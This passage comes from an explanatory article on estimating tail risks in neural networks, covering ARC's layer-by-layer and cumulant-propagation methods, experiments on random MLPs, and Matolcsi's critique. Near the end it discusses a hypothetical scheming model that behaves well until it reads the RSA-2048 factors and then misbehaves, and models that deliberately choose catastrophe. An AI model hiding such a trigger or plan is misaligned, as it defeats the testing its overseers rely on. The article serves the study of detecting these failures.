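But lowering the estimate may not lower the true probability. In this example, training might reduce the usual margins while leaving a one-in-a-million combination of words that still triggers the token. The estimate would then fall about 300-fold, while the true probability would barely change. David Matolcsi, who spent a year at the Alignment Research Center and later wrote a critique of its research programme, raises this problem, known as Goodharting, in which optimising a measure makes it less reliable. He still considers the idea promising if developers treat the estimate only as a number to push down, and he thinks experiments with much simpler tools than the Center envisages could be useful.

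Wu and Hilton proposed this kind of training but did not try it. They point to a related method, latent adversarial training, which looks for harmful changes to a model's internal activations and trains the model to resist them. Like extrapolation, it can work when searching for harmful inputs is hard.

### Modelling every layer

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes how an estimator might use the whole network. The estimator starts with a probability distribution over inputs, then calculates an approximate distribution for each layer's activations from the previous one until it reaches the output. To cover behaviour more complicated than a single token, the proposal adds a catastrophe detector, a second network that outputs 1 if the model's action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The method treats the two networks as one and estimates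 the probability that the combined network outputs 1.

The simplest version is covariance propagation, the joint normal approximation that performed poorly when Gabriel Wu tried it on the token benchmark. The approximation can be very inaccurate in the tail, even for a single neuron. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If its input is standard normal, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and exceeds 5 with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly 200 million times too low. The next layer adds up many such outputs, which makes the distribution closer to normal, but the approximation generally remains worst in the tails.

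A more flexible version represents an activation as a sum of features,

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where each vⱼ is a fixed direction and each aⱼ is a random strength. The strengths are independent and can have distributions of any shape, and there may be more features than dimensions. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to break activations into features in a similar way. But sparse autoencoders learn from sampled activations, which would probably include no catastrophic cases. Here, the method would calculate each layer's features from the previous layer's distribution, so in principle they could represent events that no sample contains. If the three neurons in the 2032 example were independent features, the method could calculate that the next layer activates the branch with probability 10⁻⁹.

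Getting the method to keep such a rare feature is difficult, because it chooses each layer's distribution to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over typical outcomes. If the branch activates once in a billion inputs and the fitted distribution makes it 1,000 times rarer than that, the divergence increases by only about 6 × 10⁻⁹. A slightly better fit to ordinary behaviour would easily outweigh that increase. The Alignment Research Center lists the choice of a more suitable measure as a major open question.

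It also considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, partly because a distribution over one layer's activations doesn't record how earlier layers produced them. Suppose the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. But if h is too complicated for the method to relate to x, the method treats the answers as two independent coin tosses and estimates a probability of 1/2. For a network that required 30 such agreements, the estimate would be about 10⁻⁹, although the true probability is 1.

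The framework also has a problem whether or not its distributions include activations that no input can produce. If they include them, as QLD's recombined activations do, the estimate can be badly wrong for a network that checks its own activations for consistency. The checks always pass on real inputs, but the method would assign some probability to their failing. If the distributions exclude impossible activations, the estimate is the exact probability of the behaviour under some distribution of real inputs. That probability can be positive only if a triggering input exists, which leaves the original problem of searching for one.

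For example, suppose a function has N possible inputs, and we can't tell whether it has one triggering input or none, with both equally likely. A sensible estimate of the probability is 1/(2N), but a method restricted to possible activations would generally have to give zero. The Center suggests keeping only summary quantities, such as the averages of products of activations, without requiring that any actual distribution could have them all.

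### Networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for a much simpler kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the token benchmark.) An MLP has no attention blocks. It alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function such as ReLU to each neuron. Wu and colleagues gave their networks random weights, then estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it.

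The algorithm tracks cumulants, which summarise the activations at each layer. First-order cumulants are the means and second-order ones are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe departures from a normal distribution, for which they are zero. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly, and uses an exact formula to update them after each matrix multiplication. It expands each activation function into a series of polynomials and keeps only the main terms. The first-order cumulants at the last layer are the estimated average outputs.

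The highest order tracked, K, determines both the accuracy and the amount of computation. Covariance propagation corresponds to K = 2. For a given number of layers, the mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n increases. For networks with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that the fastest version needs about 1/n of the computation of direct sampling to reach the same error, provided the network is wide enough and the required error is small.

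The savings were also large in experiments, at least for shallow networks. For ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat direct sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current code, steps that account for little of the arithmetic take most of the running time.

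To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in networks with four hidden layers by a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 direct samples. For probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695, its relative error was under 30%. Direct sampling would need about 6 million runs to match this. The algorithm still beat every baseline at probabilities as low as about 2 × 10⁻⁸. These results are much better than any tail extrapolation has achieved on the token benchmark, but the events tested here involve one neuron crossing a threshold in a network with no learned structure.

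Wu and colleagues also trained a network on estimates of this kind. They used gradient descent to make a random network of width 8 imitate another of width 16, calculating the average error instead of sampling it. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. It shows that one can train on a calculated estimate, but it didn't test whether such training can remove a rare failure, because the task didn't involve one.

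Unlike these networks, trained transformers have attention blocks, and their inputs are texts whose distribution has no simple formula. The algorithm's error also grows with depth, unlike sampling error. Most importantly, the accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, and training gives the weights structure. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a combination of structure and randomness, but leave the details to future work. *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. Even here, the Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

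The whole programme depends on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has a short description of its structure that would let a calculation estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. According to the Alignment Research Center, a difference too large to be chance must have some structural cause, such as two parts of the circuit sharing an input. A calculation that accounted for this cause could also arrive at 49%.

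Someone would still have to find the description. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's view, proposes recording structure while training creates it. One reason is that it may be possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of them could help find the description. The same account acknowledges that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding and using structure.

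### Whether good estimates are possible

Matolcsi doubts that the obstacles are only technical. He asks us to imagine giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there, which nobody can calculate from its weights.

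He makes a similar point about inputs. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the frequencies gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² that a prompt has all three. But if the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times as high. The correlation depends on what people write, so even a complete understanding of the model might not reveal it.

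Complexity theory also rules out a fully general solution, under standard assumptions. The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would therefore also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

The Center replies that estimates can be useful without being accurate in every case. It illustrates this with logical formulas made of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". A random assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8. For a random formula with C clauses, a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random assignment satisfies all of them is (7/8)ᶜ, which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 150 clauses. The estimate may be wrong for a particular formula, and finding a satisfying assignment may be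 infeasible, but the estimate is right on average over random formulas.

An estimate that treats a formula as random would be poor if someone had chosen the formula because many assignments satisfy it. Similarly, treating a trained network as random would give a very poor estimate of its behaviour. But the information used in training was enough to determine the weights. The Center hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it with the same information, using about as much compute as training.

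It adds that the estimate only has to distinguish a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe from one that never does. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would be extremely unlikely to produce one by accident. If the probability of such an action were 10⁻⁸ for the harmful model and 10⁻²⁰ for the harmless one, even an estimator that was often wrong by a factor of 1,000 could tell them apart.

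This answers the complexity-theory objection better than it answers Matolcsi's examples, because an accidental threat at the end of a long reply does not come from a deliberate choice that an estimator could find in the weights. Matolcsi reports that the Center usually responds that estimates only need to reflect what the model itself "knows". He finds this standard reasonable but unclear, and he expects that a model usually does not know how often random inputs will make it misbehave. He argues that if the standard means extracting a probability that a scheming model uses in its own plans, the problem becomes getting the model to reveal what it knows. Estimating probabilities over many inputs would not help with that.

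Even a perfect estimator might miss a model's deliberate plan to misbehave. Matolcsi describes an example from Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, in which a model behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Unless the testers know the factors, any input distribution they construct will give them a negligible probability, since a random guess at one factor would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. An accurate estimate of the risk would be just as small, and training to reduce it would have practically no effect. The Center acknowledges that it needs more advanced methods for such cases. Hilton suggests specifying a distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, without producing any of them. Nobody has built an estimator that can use such a description.

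### How far the tests go

The experiments with QLD and GA-AMLS differ greatly from these cases. They cover one output token at a time, inputs made of independent tokens, and models with at most four layers.

The single-token restriction is less severe than it looks because, as Wu and Hilton note, a second model can turn a complicated behaviour into one output. For example, to test whether a model writes buggy code, one could give the code to GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and check whether the answer ends in "YES". In principle, QLD could then use the second model's final activations. But those activations would reflect the first model only through the text it wrote, so QLD would still miss a branch that no sampled input triggered.

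To move beyond independent tokens, Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model to generate the inputs and adapting some of the methods accordingly.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts and Angell and colleagues' importance sampling involved much larger models, but neither method extrapolated from final activations, so their results don't show how QLD or GA-AMLS would perform at that scale.

Wider models are also likely to cause difficulties because whitening requires estimating the variance in every direction. With 65,536 runs, there are 128 samples per dimension at a width of 512 but only 16 at a width of 4,096. If the activations were normal with a true variance of one in every direction, the sample variances would range from about 0.83 to 1.18 at the smaller width and from about 0.56 to 1.56 at the larger one. Keeping the same precision at a width of 4,096 would require about 524,000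 runs.
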